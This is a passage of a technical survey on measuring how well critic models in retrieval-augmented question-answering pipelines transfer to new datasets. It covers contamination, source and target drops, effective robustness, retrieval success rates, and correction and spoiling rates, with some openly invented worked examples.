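A supposedly new question can resemble a training question, as an example from PatternBloom shows. The agent stores 27 reasoning outlines from its own successful training runs on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. When asked a Bamboogle question about who commanded the mission that had the first spacewalk, it retrieved an outline from a HotpotQA training question (rank the candidates by date, then look up a fact about the top-ranked one) and correctly answered Pavel Belyayev.

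The question and the outline had a similarity of 1.00, the highest possible. Even quite different questions can score this high, because PatternBloom reduces questions to 14 broad patterns with a few entity types attached. Still, the example shows that a dataset can be missing from the training list even though training already covered similar reasoning.

Training and test sets can also share individual passages. A Wikipedia passage used to train a critic on PopQA drafts might appear again in a HotpotQA test. Developers can check for this by listing the article titles in the critic's training passages and reporting the gain separately on test questions whose passages come from other articles. If the gain holds on those questions, familiarity with particular articles is unlikely to explain it.

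### Exposure before training began

The exposure labels above cover only the training that each study describes. Language models first train on web text, which almost certainly includes Wikipedia and may include the benchmarks. SQuAD dates from 2016, HotpotQA from 2018 and PopQA, the newest of the seven, from 2023. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in these experiments came out in 2024, so their training text could contain questions and answers from all seven.

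A test question is contaminated when the model was trained on it together with its reference answer and can repeat the answer. Training on the Wikipedia article that contains the answer doesn't count, because it gives the model ordinary background knowledge that also benefits RAG users. Contamination can lower or raise the measured gain from refinement, depending on which model is affected. If the generator has memorized the answer, its first draft is correct and refinement has nothing to fix, so the gain falls. If the critic has memorized it, the critic can include the answer in its comment to the generator, which raises the gain even if the critic is bad at criticism.

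There is little direct evidence about whether the models saw these datasets in training. Ge and Huang state that GPT-4o-mini did not see their test questions in pretraining and that Qwen2.5-72B did not see them in instruction tuning, though they accept that the pretraining text overlaps with the datasets' sources. They report no test to support either claim, and outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o-mini's training data. Wei and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues report no contamination test either.

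Wei and colleagues do report how well their generators answer without any passages, which puts a rough limit on how much memory could matter. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter generator, before any critique:

| Test set | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| Natural Questions | 48.1% | 63.6% |
| PopQA | 25.4% | 65.3% |

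The model can answer from memory almost all the TriviaQA questions it gets right. This could equally well be because the facts are famous or because the questions leaked into its training data. The 2WikiMultiHopQA figure also includes lucky guesses, since some of its questions have only two possible answers. With AlignRAG's critic, accuracy on that set rises to 49.8%, barely above the same generator's accuracy without passages. PopQA is a better test of a retrieval pipeline because the model can answer only a quarter of its questions from memory.

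Results on the two held-out sets in AlignRAG give some evidence that the critic's base model had not memorized their answers. Used as a generator with passages and no critic, the base model scored 17.1% on HotpotQA and 6.1% on SQuAD. A model that had memorized the reference answers should score much higher, unless the instruction to explain the answer from the passages kept it from using memorized answers.

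Guo and colleagues use a measurement that developers could adapt to study this further. Their concern is an agent that settles on an answer from memory and then searches only to confirm it. They take the agent's next action $a$, which contains $m$ tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and compare its probability with and without access to the passages $E$ that the agent has just retrieved:

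$$s = \frac{1}{m}\left[\log p(a \mid h, E) - \log p(a \mid h, M(E))\right]$$

Here $h$ is everything that came before the passages, and $M(E)$ means the passages stay in the input but the model cannot attend to them while it scores the action. A score near zero means the agent would have been about as likely to take the action without the passages. A positive score means the passages made the action more likely.

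Guo and colleagues use $s$ as a training reward, but the same calculation could compare test sets. A developer would score correct drafts and useful critiques with the passages visible and then hidden. If a critic names the right answer just as confidently with the passages hidden, it is probably relying on memory. This still doesn't distinguish a leaked question from a well-known fact. Rewording the questions would help, because accuracy should drop only if the model has memorized a particular wording. The developer could also replace the answer in the passages with an invented name. A critic that still gives the original answer isn't using the passages.

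Contamination distorts a comparison of gains most when it affects the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets unequally. If the critic has memorized the same share of answers in both sets, both gains may be too high while the difference between them stays about right.

### Cleaner and wider shifts

A cleaner shift changes only one thing. SQuADShifts, which Awadalla and colleagues include in their tests, comes close. It applies SQuAD's method of collecting questions to four kinds of text: new Wikipedia articles (7,938 questions), *New York Times* articles (10,065), Reddit posts (9,803) and Amazon reviews (9,885). The new Wikipedia set acts as a control. If a critic's gain holds there but shrinks on the reviews, the type of text is a more likely cause than the way people wrote the questions.

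For a RAG pipeline, SQuADShifts questions are even more ambiguous than SQuAD's. A question about what the reviewer disliked, for example, could refer to any review in the collection. It would make more sense to skip the search and give the pipeline the correct paragraph along with four distracting ones. This tests the generator and critic on unfamiliar text, but not the retriever.

A wider shift changes several things at once and is closer to what many users will face. Awadalla and colleagues also tested on 1,504 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Using it in a RAG pipeline means replacing Wikipedia with medical literature, so the topic, vocabulary and document collection all change. Financial questions can differ even more. FinQA, for example, asks for calculations based on the text and tables of company earnings reports, so the critic has to check arithmetic as well as wording.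 A smaller gain on such a set would matter to a bank but be hard to explain, because any of these changes could have caused it.

The results for SQuAD-trained models show why a wide range of test sets is worth using. The best model on SQuAD, which had trained fully on its questions, scored more than 10 points higher there than the best model that had only seen examples in its prompt. On the other 15 datasets, the two models averaged about the same.

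The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use questions written after the training cutoff. The cutoff should be the latest among all the models in the pipeline, since a newer critic may have been trained on answers that an older generator was not. The documents searched must also be recent enough to contain the answers. Xiao and colleagues search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which doesn't cover later events.

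Live web search solves this. Hao and colleagues add a web search tool to get more recent information than their 2018 copy of Wikipedia contains. But once a benchmark is online, such a tool can retrieve the page that lists its questions and answers, even if no model trained on that page. Developers can reduce this risk by saving a copy of the documents before they publish the questions and by blocking sites that host the dataset.

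New questions often differ from old ones in topic and difficulty, which makes a change in the gain hard to interpret. The most informative design would borrow from SQuADShifts and collect HotpotQA-style questions in the same way from articles written before and after the cutoff. Comparing the gains on the two sets would test for contamination with less interference from other differences. Collecting these questions would take far more work than downloading another benchmark.

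### Recording what each component has seen

Developers can avoid most labelling problems by recording each component's exposure before testing. The table below does this for CRITIC-R1 and leaves the last column for a new test set. "Seen" means the component trained on questions from that dataset, or developers used the dataset to make design choices. "Related" means the component trained on another dataset that shares source questions with that one. "Check" marks a cell that has to be checked against the component's own documentation, and "possible" marks exposure that outsiders can rarely rule out. A dataset is a candidate for an out-of-distribution test of the whole pipeline only if its column has no "seen" or "related" entry.

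| Component | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | ASQA | TriviaQA | PopQA | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic training | Seen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | |
| Generator training for search | Seen | Seen | Related | Unseen | Unseen | |
| Retriever training | Check | Check | Check | Check | Check | |
| Prompts and settings | Seen | Check | Check | Check | Check | |
| Pretraining of the language models | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | |

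## Separating harder questions and worse retrieval from failed transfer

A pipeline may score lower on a new dataset because its critic overfitted to the training data, because the new questions are harder for any system, or because the retriever finds the answer less often. The last two can also shrink the gain from refinement, so reporting gains instead of raw accuracy doesn't rule them out.

### Splitting the drop in two

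Calderon and colleagues call the usual comparison, accuracy on the training dataset minus accuracy on the new one, the source drop. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists it among the metrics for out-of-distribution performance. The target drop is the accuracy the system would reach on the new dataset if trained on it, minus the accuracy it reaches there when trained elsewhere.

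Write $A_{ST}$ for the accuracy of a system trained on dataset $S$ (the source) and tested on dataset $T$ (the target). Then

$$\underbrace{A_{SS}-A_{ST}}_{\text{source drop}} \;=\; \underbrace{A_{TT}-A_{ST}}_{\text{target drop}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{SS}-A_{TT}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

This always holds, because $A_{TT}$ cancels on the right. The hard part is measuring $A_{TT}$, which means training another system on the target data.

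The earlier thought experiment, in which a model trained on domain A is tested on B and C, covers two of the four combinations of positive and negative drops. A model trained on C that scores 85 on both A and B supplies the other two:

| Move | Score at home | Score after the move | Score if trained on the target | Source drop | Target drop | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
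| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |

The move from C to A is the easiest to misread. The score rises by 15 points, so most studies would report excellent transfer, but training on A would have added another 5. The target drop can also be negative when the source data are cleaner or more varied than the target data.

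Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven language tasks to see how often each case occurs, with enough labelled examples in every domain for both training and testing. They measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across 21 models, some fine-tuned and some given only a few examples in the prompt.

Their question-answering shifts were between SQuAD topics. For RoBERTa-large, one of the larger fine-tuned models, the average drop was only 0.29 points, the worst source drop was 6.01 points, and the worst target drop was 2.53 points. Across the fine-tuned question-answering models, the difference in difficulty accounted for about 75% of the variation in the source drop, but only 14% of the variation in the target drop. Some of that contrast arises because the difference in difficulty is one of the two terms that make up the source drop. The 75% figure still means that difficulty varied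 more between shifts than transfer did.

A model's score on a new topic also had almost no correlation with its score on the training topic (−0.06), but it had a correlation of 0.68 with the score of a model trained on the new topic. The difficulty of the new topic was therefore a much better predictor of a model's score there than the model's score on its training topic.

Estimating transfer from the difference in vocabulary between two domains requires no training. This worked moderately well for sentiment analysis, but for question answering the difference had essentially zero correlation with either drop.

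These shifts are much milder than moving a RAG pipeline from HotpotQA to SQuAD, so the drops there may not be as small. The warning about difficulty probably still applies, because difficulty can vary more across a wider range of datasets.

### Two critics tested on two datasets

To measure the target drop for a critic, a developer can train one critic on HotpotQA and another on SQuAD, then test both on both datasets. The generator, the passages and the number of training questions stay the same throughout. The accuracies below are invented:

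| Critic | Tested on HotpotQA | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% |
| Trained on HotpotQA | 48% | 28% |
| Trained on SQuAD | 43% | 31% |

The critic trained on HotpotQA scores 48% on HotpotQA and 28% on SQuAD, a source drop of 20 points. The critic trained on SQuAD reaches only 31% on SQuAD, so the HotpotQA critic's target drop is 3 points and the other 17 come from harder data. The SQuAD critic scores 43% on HotpotQA, which gives it a source drop of −12 points. Its target drop is 5 points, because the HotpotQA critic scores 48% on the same data. The SQuAD critic therefore transfers slightly worse by target drop, even though its source drop is much lower.

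The two source drops average 4 points, and so do the two target drops, because differences in difficulty cancel out when every dataset serves equally often as source and target. A developer can therefore average the ordinary drops after running the full grid, but not after testing in only one direction.

The same reasoning applies to gains. Write $G_{ST}$ for the gain on $T$ from a critic trained on $S$:

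$$G_{SS}-G_{ST} \;=\; (G_{TT}-G_{ST}) \;+\; (G_{SS}-G_{TT})$$

The left side is the ID gain minus the OOD gain. The HotpotQA critic gains 8 points on HotpotQA and 3 on SQuAD, a difference of 5. A critic trained on SQuAD gains 6 points on SQuAD, so 3 of the 5 points (6 − 3) are a failure to transfer. The other 2 (8 − 6) arise because even the SQuAD critic gains less on SQuAD than the HotpotQA critic does on HotpotQA, perhaps because fewer of the errors on SQuAD are fixable.

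The first term on the right equals the target drop in accuracy, because the pipeline without a critic has the same score on $T$ whichever critic is being tested. This makes a critic's target drop especially easy to interpret. On SQuAD, the HotpotQA critic adds 3 of the 6 points that a critic trained on SQuAD would add.

The result depends on the quality of the reference critic. If the SQuAD critic trained on badly written critiques, the target drop will look too small. The drop can also look too large, because a SQuAD critic may learn that reference answers are words copied from a paragraph and tell the generator to shorten its answer to match. That raises the SQuAD score without improving the critic's judgement of evidence, and the HotpotQA critic would score lower because it had not learned this convention.

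*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) applies this comparison to a different judge, a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether code is correct. When the fitting data came from the same benchmark as the test problems (HumanEval), mean accuracy was 50%. It fell to 43% with fitting data from a second benchmark and 42% with synthetic data. The test set was the same each time, so these are target drops of 7 and 8 points. The choice of fitting data mattered much more on another benchmark, BigCodeBench, so a method's target drop can vary with the benchmark it is tested on.

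The published critic studies nearly form a crossed design by accident, because HotpotQA and Natural Questions are each in-domain for one of the critics in AlignRAG and CRITIC-R1 and out-of-domain for the other. The two sets of results can't be combined, because the studies also use different generators and scoring rules, and either difference could change a score by more than the typical drop on out-of-domain data. Wei and colleagues could provide the missing comparison by replacing 2,000 of their critic's 10,000 training questions with HotpotQA questions and testing on HotpotQA again.

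### Comparing a system with a trend

A crossed design needs training data from the target, which a company with 200 test questions about its own documents doesn't have. Measuring effective robustness requires only test scores, but from many systems.

The idea rests on a pattern that researchers first studied closely in image recognition: systems with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy, by a predictable amount. Effective robustness is the OOD accuracy beyond that prediction. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, describe the usual calculation. Fit a line to a set of baseline systems, with both accuracies on the logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. For a system with ID accuracy $x$ and OOD accuracy $y$, the effective robustness is

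$$\rho = y - \operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and $\operatorname{expit}$ converts from the logit scale back to an ordinary accuracy.

The plot uses a logit scale because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Rising from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while rising from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. The logit scale reflects this by stretching the ends of the range, which brings the points closer to a straight line.

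Suppose the fitted line has $w = 1$ and $b = -1$ (again invented). Its predictions are:

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35.6% | 24.4 points |
| 70% | 46.2% | 23.8 points |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 points |

The 90% system drops about half as much as the 60% system, yet both have an effective robustness of zero, so a smaller drop can simply mean a better system. A system with 70% ID and 45% OOD accuracy is 1.2 points below the line, while one with 60% and 40% is 4.4 points above it despite answering fewer OOD questions correctly.

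The more regular the pattern, the more such a line can be trusted. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found the pattern very regular for most of the shifts they tried. For 1,060 models tested on one pair of datasets, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the model's settings moved models along the line but not off it. The pattern did not hold for detecting tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

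Awadalla and colleagues looked for the pattern in question answering in 2022. They tested their roughly 350 models with SQuAD as the ID set and the 15 other datasets as OOD sets. Fully fine-tuned models of different designs followed the same trend, and model size made little difference. Two training methods meant to improve robustness did not raise OOD performance above that trend.

Neither did methods that train only a small share of the weights, including LoRA, which Wei and colleagues later used for the AlignRAG critic. LoRA is therefore no reason to expect less overfitting. Models that had seen no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt, were above the trend. When GPT models were tuned on small numbers of examples, effective robustness declined as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. These models are old and read a supplied paragraph instead of searching for one, but the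 last experiment is worth repeating with critics. A developer could train critics on increasing numbers of questions and check whether the OOD gain stops growing before the ID gain does.

More recent work on language models gives less reason to use one line for all of them. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining data determined how a model's loss (its prediction error on text) on one dataset related to its loss on another, while size and architecture had little effect. If the same is true of question-answering accuracy, systems built on Qwen and Llama models may need separate lines.

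Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether a model that does better on one OOD dataset than its ID performance predicts also does so on others. They fine-tuned two families of models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, tested them repeatedly during training and subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual OOD accuracy. The differences on two OOD datasets were sometimes positively and sometimes negatively correlated, depending on the model. One 30-billion-parameter model averaged 86.0% on one OOD dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The experiments covered only this task and used at most 128 training examples per run. The results are still a reason not to assume that a critic that does well on SQuAD will do well on medical questions.

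Wrong training labels can reverse the relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In the image experiments of *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Stopping training early prevented this reversal. Critics often learn from another model's judgements, so their training labels contain errors too.

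Two or three systems can't establish a trend. Any two points lie on a line, and a few more help little if their ID scores are close together. *GLARE* (2026), for example, reports results for models fine-tuned to turn questions into database queries. Four of them had ID accuracy of around 95%, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 30.3% to 40.0%. A fifth, with half a billion parameters, failed almost completely on both tests. A line through all five would fit well, but the failed model would determine nearly all of its slope.

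The AlignRAG results have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues report six runs without a trained critic: three generators, each alone and with self-critique. Their ID averages span less than 4 points, which is too narrow a range to estimate a slope reliably. A line fitted to these runs on logit axes predicts 24.7% OOD accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter generator with the trained critic. A gentler line through the same midpoint, with a slope of 1, predicts 17.8%. The measured accuracy was 29.9%, so the effective robustness is about 5 points using the fitted line and 12 using the gentler one.

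Another problem with these estimates is that the five ID datasets are in-distribution for the trained critic but not for the six other runs, which had no critic training. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on two different collections and found that, whichever collection supplied the ID test set, the models trained on the other one looked more robust. A model that wasn't trained on the ID distribution scores lower on the ID test set, which lowers the predicted out-of-distribution score it must exceed to look robust.

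In AlignRAG this bias would favour the six untrained runs, so the trained critic's positive result is mild evidence of transfer. A better comparison would predict OOD accuracy from two ID test sets together, one for each kind of training data. When Shi and colleagues did this, an apparent advantage of 3.9 points for one group of models fell to 0.6. Their fit used 148 models, far more than any critic study has reported. A developer could add data points with little extra effort by saving critics at different stages of training or training them on subsets of the data, but should apply the resulting line only to critics of that kind.

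### How often the passages contain the answer

Neither the target drop nor effective robustness shows where in the pipeline the accuracy was lost. Let $r$ be the share of questions whose retrieved passages contain the answer. Let $a_1$ be the accuracy on those questions and $a_0$ the accuracy on the others. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0$$

Suppose $a_1 = 0.75$ and $a_0 = 0.15$ on both the ID and OOD sets. If retrieval succeeds on 75% of ID questions, accuracy is 60%. If it succeeds on only 35% of OOD questions, accuracy is 36%, a drop of 24 points with no change in the generator or the critic.

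Worse retrieval can shrink the gain in the same way. Suppose the critic adds 8 points when the answer is in the retrieved passages and 1 point when it isn't. The overall gain is then about 6.3 points on a dataset with $r = 0.75$ and 3.5 on one with $r = 0.35$. A study that reported only those two gains would seem to have found overfitting, although the critic's gain on each kind of question was the same in both datasets.

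In practice, $a_1$ and $a_0$ will change as well. The fall from ID to OOD accuracy then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = \Delta r\,(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0) \;+\; \bar r\,\Delta a_1 \;+\; (1-\bar r)\,\Delta a_0$$

Here $\Delta$ means the ID value minus the OOD value, and a bar means the average of the two. If $a_1$ falls to 0.65 and $a_0$ to 0.10 in the example, OOD accuracy is about 29% and the total fall is 30.75 points. Poorer retrieval accounts for 23 of these points, lower accuracy with the right passages for 5.5, and lower accuracy without them for 2.25. The critic could contribute only to the last two parts, and harder questions could also cause them.

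The simplest way to correct the critic's gain is to measure it separately on questions whose passages contain the answer and questions whose passages don't, then combine the two using the same $r$ for both datasets. In the example above, the corrected gains would be identical.

The method depends on a sensible definition of "contains the answer". Searching for the answer string is easy but too generous, because a passage can contain the right words without answering the question. A HotpotQA answer can also appear in one passage while the article that links it to the question is missing. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sets a stricter standard: a language model reads the question and the passages and judges whether they are enough to infer the answer. (One of the printed prompts has the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" swapped, so it needs correcting before use.)

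A developer should also measure accuracy with no passages. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChipLingo*, a company team training models to answer questions about chip-design software, measured how much accuracy changes when passages containing the answer, or irrelevant ones, are added. With $m$ for the accuracy without passages, the earlier formula becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = m + r\,(a_1 - m) + (1-r)\,(a_0 - m)$$

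If $m$ is 0.25 in the running example, good passages add 50 points compared with answering from memory, and failed retrieval subtracts 10. The company team also found that models trained on the subject relied more on memory and less on retrieved text. Training on data with correct, irrelevant and incomplete passages reduced the problem. A developer who fine-tunes the generator for a new domain may therefore change $a_1$ and $a_0$ even if the retriever stays the same.

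### AlignRAG's retrievers

The AlignRAG comparison does not keep the retriever the same. Wei and colleagues assigned retrievers to datasets as follows:

| Retriever | Datasets | Label for the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS MARCO | PopQA, TriviaQA | ID |
| DPR | Natural Questions | ID |
| GTR | ASQA | ID |
| BM25 | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ID |
| e5-base-v2 | HotpotQA, SQuAD | OOD |

The ID assignments come from an earlier system, InstructRAG. The change of retriever for the OOD datasets affects any comparison between the ID and OOD averages, including the fall from 62.1% to 29.9% for the 7-billion-parameter generator with the trained critic, but it doesn't undermine comparisons between AlignRAG and self-critique on a single dataset. The direction of the effect is unknown. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while e5 compares learned representations of meaning and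 may well be the better retriever. The paper's results tables don't include $r$ for any dataset.

Failed retrieval can't fully explain the low SQuAD score. Without a critic, the same generator answered 9.0% of the questions correctly. If its $a_1$ was 0.75, at most 12% of the questions could have had the answer in their passages. But the trained critic raised accuracy to 26.1% without any new search, so at least another 17% of the questions were answerable from the passages or from what the models learned in training.

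On HotpotQA, AlignRAG's generator scored 18.5% without a critic, compared with about 50% for the CRITIC-R1 generator, which is the same size. The scores are not directly comparable, because the CRITIC-R1 generator had trained on HotpotQA and the scoring rules differ. Still, a gap of about 30 points on the same dataset suggests that something besides hard questions lowered AlignRAG's baseline. If the cause was something a critic can easily fix, such as answers in the wrong form, the rise in average OOD accuracy from 13.8% to 29.9% with the trained critic would be less impressive than it looks.

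Wei and colleagues did examine retrieval quality by scoring their systems with and without the answer in the passages. They highlight four of the margins over self-critique. The last column below gives the overall margin from their main comparison:

| Dataset and generator | Answer in the passages? | Margin in that condition | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | No | 5.6 points | 4.3 points |
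| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 3.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 4.7 points | 3.7 points |
| ASQA, Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

The most surprising result is on Natural Questions, where the trained critic had a larger advantage when the passages lacked the answer than it had overall. If the two conditions divide up the same test questions, its advantage must have been below the overall 4.3 points when the passages contained the answer. Wei and colleagues attribute correct answers in the missing-answer cases partly to knowledge stored in the base model. That fits the critic's training on correct answers that its passages didn't support, and it means part of the margin comes from this stored knowledge rather than from closer reading of the passages.

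The critic trained on all five datasets in these tests. The results indicate that it helps on these datasets under both good and bad retrieval, but there are no matching figures for HotpotQA and SQuAD, where they would help explain the drop. Two more experiments would settle most of the question. The first would run e5 on all seven datasets, which removes the change of retriever. The second would report $r$, $a_1$ and $a_0$ for each dataset with and without the critic, since even a single retriever will succeed more often on some datasets than on others.

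### Changing only the document collection

The best recent evidence of how much retrieval can distort these comparisons comes from search agents. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked 295,331 of the documents that annotators had marked as necessary for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue questions. They added the missing documents and tested agents on both versions.

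One agent, trained by the Search-R1 method with the expanded collection, averaged 49.5% on the expanded version and 39.9% on the original. Nothing about the agent changed between the two tests. Its exact-match scores were:

| Test set | Label for the agent | Original collection | Expanded collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | ID | 46.0% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA | ID | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| MuSiQue | ID | 21.5% | 27.0% |
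| PopQA | OOD | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| Bamboogle | OOD | 49.0% | 47.0% |

With each dataset counted equally, the agent's ID average is about 7 points above its OOD average on the expanded collection and about 5 points below it on the original. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the agent transfers imperfectly, and the second that it does better on OOD datasets. Neither collection is neutral, because the documents added to the expanded one support only the three ID datasets, and the gaps in the original hurt some datasets far more than others.

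The collection also changed which training method looked best. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested four methods on the expanded version, Search-R1 came first, and the best and worst methods were almost 5 points apart. On the original version, Search-R1 came third, and the gap was only about 1 point. Zhao and colleagues did not compare different retrievers on the same collection, so the size of the retriever's effect remains open.

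Missing documents can also interfere with training. The original collection lacked necessary evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, and training rewarded it for what were probably guesses from memory. After Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 questions from training, the scores of agents trained on different collections differed by about 1 point or less. A critic trained on drafts with incomplete evidence could similarly learn to approve answers that sound familiar.

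CRITIC-R1 also searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If that copy has the same gaps, some wrong HotpotQA drafts can't be corrected from the passages, which would reduce the gain on the critic's own training dataset. The gain there was smaller than the average gain on the OOD sets, so missing documents might be hiding a loss in transfer. HotpotQA lists the supporting articles for every question, so Xiao and colleagues could recompute the HotpotQA gain using only questions whose supporting articles were retrieved, and compare it with the gain on OOD questions whose passages also contain enough evidence.

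## Corrected and spoiled answers

Refinement can change accuracy only by making wrong drafts right or right drafts wrong. The correction rate is the share of wrong drafts that it makes right, and the spoiling rate is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. With both rates, a developer can tell whether a critic works differently on new data or whether the mix of right and wrong drafts is different there.

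### From rates to gains

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the drafts, $c$ the correction rate and $s$ the spoiling rate. Accuracy after refinement is $a(1-s) + (1-a)c$, and subtracting $a$ leaves the gain:

$$G = (1-a)\,c \;-\; a\,s$$

This follows from how the answers are counted, so it holds for any system. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy after self-correction in the same way, into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

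Suppose a critic corrects 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of right ones on every dataset. Its gain still depends on how good the drafts are:

| Draft accuracy | Corrected (points) | Spoiled (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 | 4 | +14 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The gain reaches zero when $a = c/(c+s)$. Above that accuracy, the same critic does more harm than good.

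Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 models that revised their own answers without new evidence. Two of the results have the same correction rate. One comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the other from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Draft accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
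| Correction rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Spoiling rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Gain | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers than the smaller model did, but it still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct. If the two models' starting accuracies were swapped, the larger model's rates of correcting and spoiling answers would raise its accuracy by about 28 points, and the smaller model's rates would lower its accuracy by about 13.

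*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if both rates stay constant over repeated rounds, accuracy on a question converges to $c/(c+s)$, the break-even point above. With the invented critic, accuracy that starts at 40% rises to 54%, then 62%, and approaches 75%, while accuracy that starts at 80% falls towards the same figure. Over a whole dataset, the correction rate will probably fall from round to round because the easiest errors are corrected first.

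### A larger gain from a worse critic

A gain that holds up on new data can hide a critic that does not. Here is another invented case:

| | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Draft accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| Correction rate | 30% | 20% |
| Spoiling rate | 5% | 10% |
| Gain | 9 points | 11 points |

On the new dataset, the critic corrects a smaller share of errors and spoils twice the share of right answers, yet its gain is larger. The gain difference, which is the ID gain minus the OOD gain, splits exactly into three parts:

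$$\Delta G = (1-\bar a)\,\Delta c \;-\; \bar a\,\Delta s \;-\; (\bar c+\bar s)\,\Delta a$$

The lower correction rate lowers the OOD gain by 5.5 points, and the higher spoiling rate lowers it by another 2.25. The larger share of wrong drafts adds 9.75 points, which more than offsets both reductions. A developer can remove the effect of draft accuracy by applying the ID and OOD rates to the same draft accuracy. At 60%, the OOD rates would give a gain of only 2 points, compared with 9 for the ID rates.

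The rates are a better guide to the critic than the gain is, but they also depend on other things, such as the kind of error in the drafts. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. A correction rate can therefore fall on a new dataset because the errors there are harder to fix. Running a frozen critic (one with no fine-tuning) on both datasets helps to separate this cause from the effect of training. If the frozen critic's correction rate falls as much as the trained critic's, training is probably not the cause.

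Yes-or-no questions distort the rates in another way, because changing a wrong answer always corrects it. A reviser that flips a share $k$ of answers at random has $c = s = k$ and a gain of $k(1-2a)$, which is positive whenever fewer than half the drafts are right. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA both contain yes-or-no questions, so it makes sense to count these separately.

Retrieval affects both rates. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, had Llama 3.1 8B draft answers from memory and then revise them with five Wikipedia passages. They tried three ways of finding the passages and kept the drafts, the model and the revision prompt the same. They report changes as shares of all 25,870 test questions, which convert to rates because 47.38% of the drafts were right:

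| Retrieval | Corrected, share of all questions | Spoiled, share of all questions | Correction rate | Spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 9.32% | 3.05% | 17.7% | 6.4% |
| BM25 | 10.58% | 3.33% | 20.1% | 7.0% |
| BM25 with reranking | 13.42% | 3.06% | 25.5% | 6.5% |

Switching from DPR to reranked BM25, with the same reviser, raised the correction rate by almost half. The spoiling rate barely changed overall, but it was much higher when no passage contained the right answer, at 16.5% with DPR and 21.1% with reranking. The model can also spoil a correct answer when a passage supports it. Asked for Henry VIII's second wife, it drafted "Anne Boleyn", read a passage that confirmed this, and switched to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentions.

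### How CRITIC-R1 became cautious

The rates matter for CRITIC-R1 because its reward penalizes false alarms more than missed errors. Xiao and colleagues compared the trained critic with the same model before training. In the table, "errors flagged" is the share of wrong drafts that the critic calls incorrect (its recall), and "false alarms" is the share of right drafts that it calls incorrect.

| Test set | Label for the critic | Accuracy without and with the trained critic | Errors flagged, before and after training | False alarms, before and after training |
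|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ID | 48.6% → 50.6% | 30.1% → 16.7% | 17.0% → 5.0% |
| Natural Questions | OOD | 51.6% → 57.5% | 31.1% → 17.6% | 10.9% → 5.9% |
| TriviaQA | OOD | 75.0% → 76.3% | 31.8% → 16.2% | 9.2% → 2.7% |
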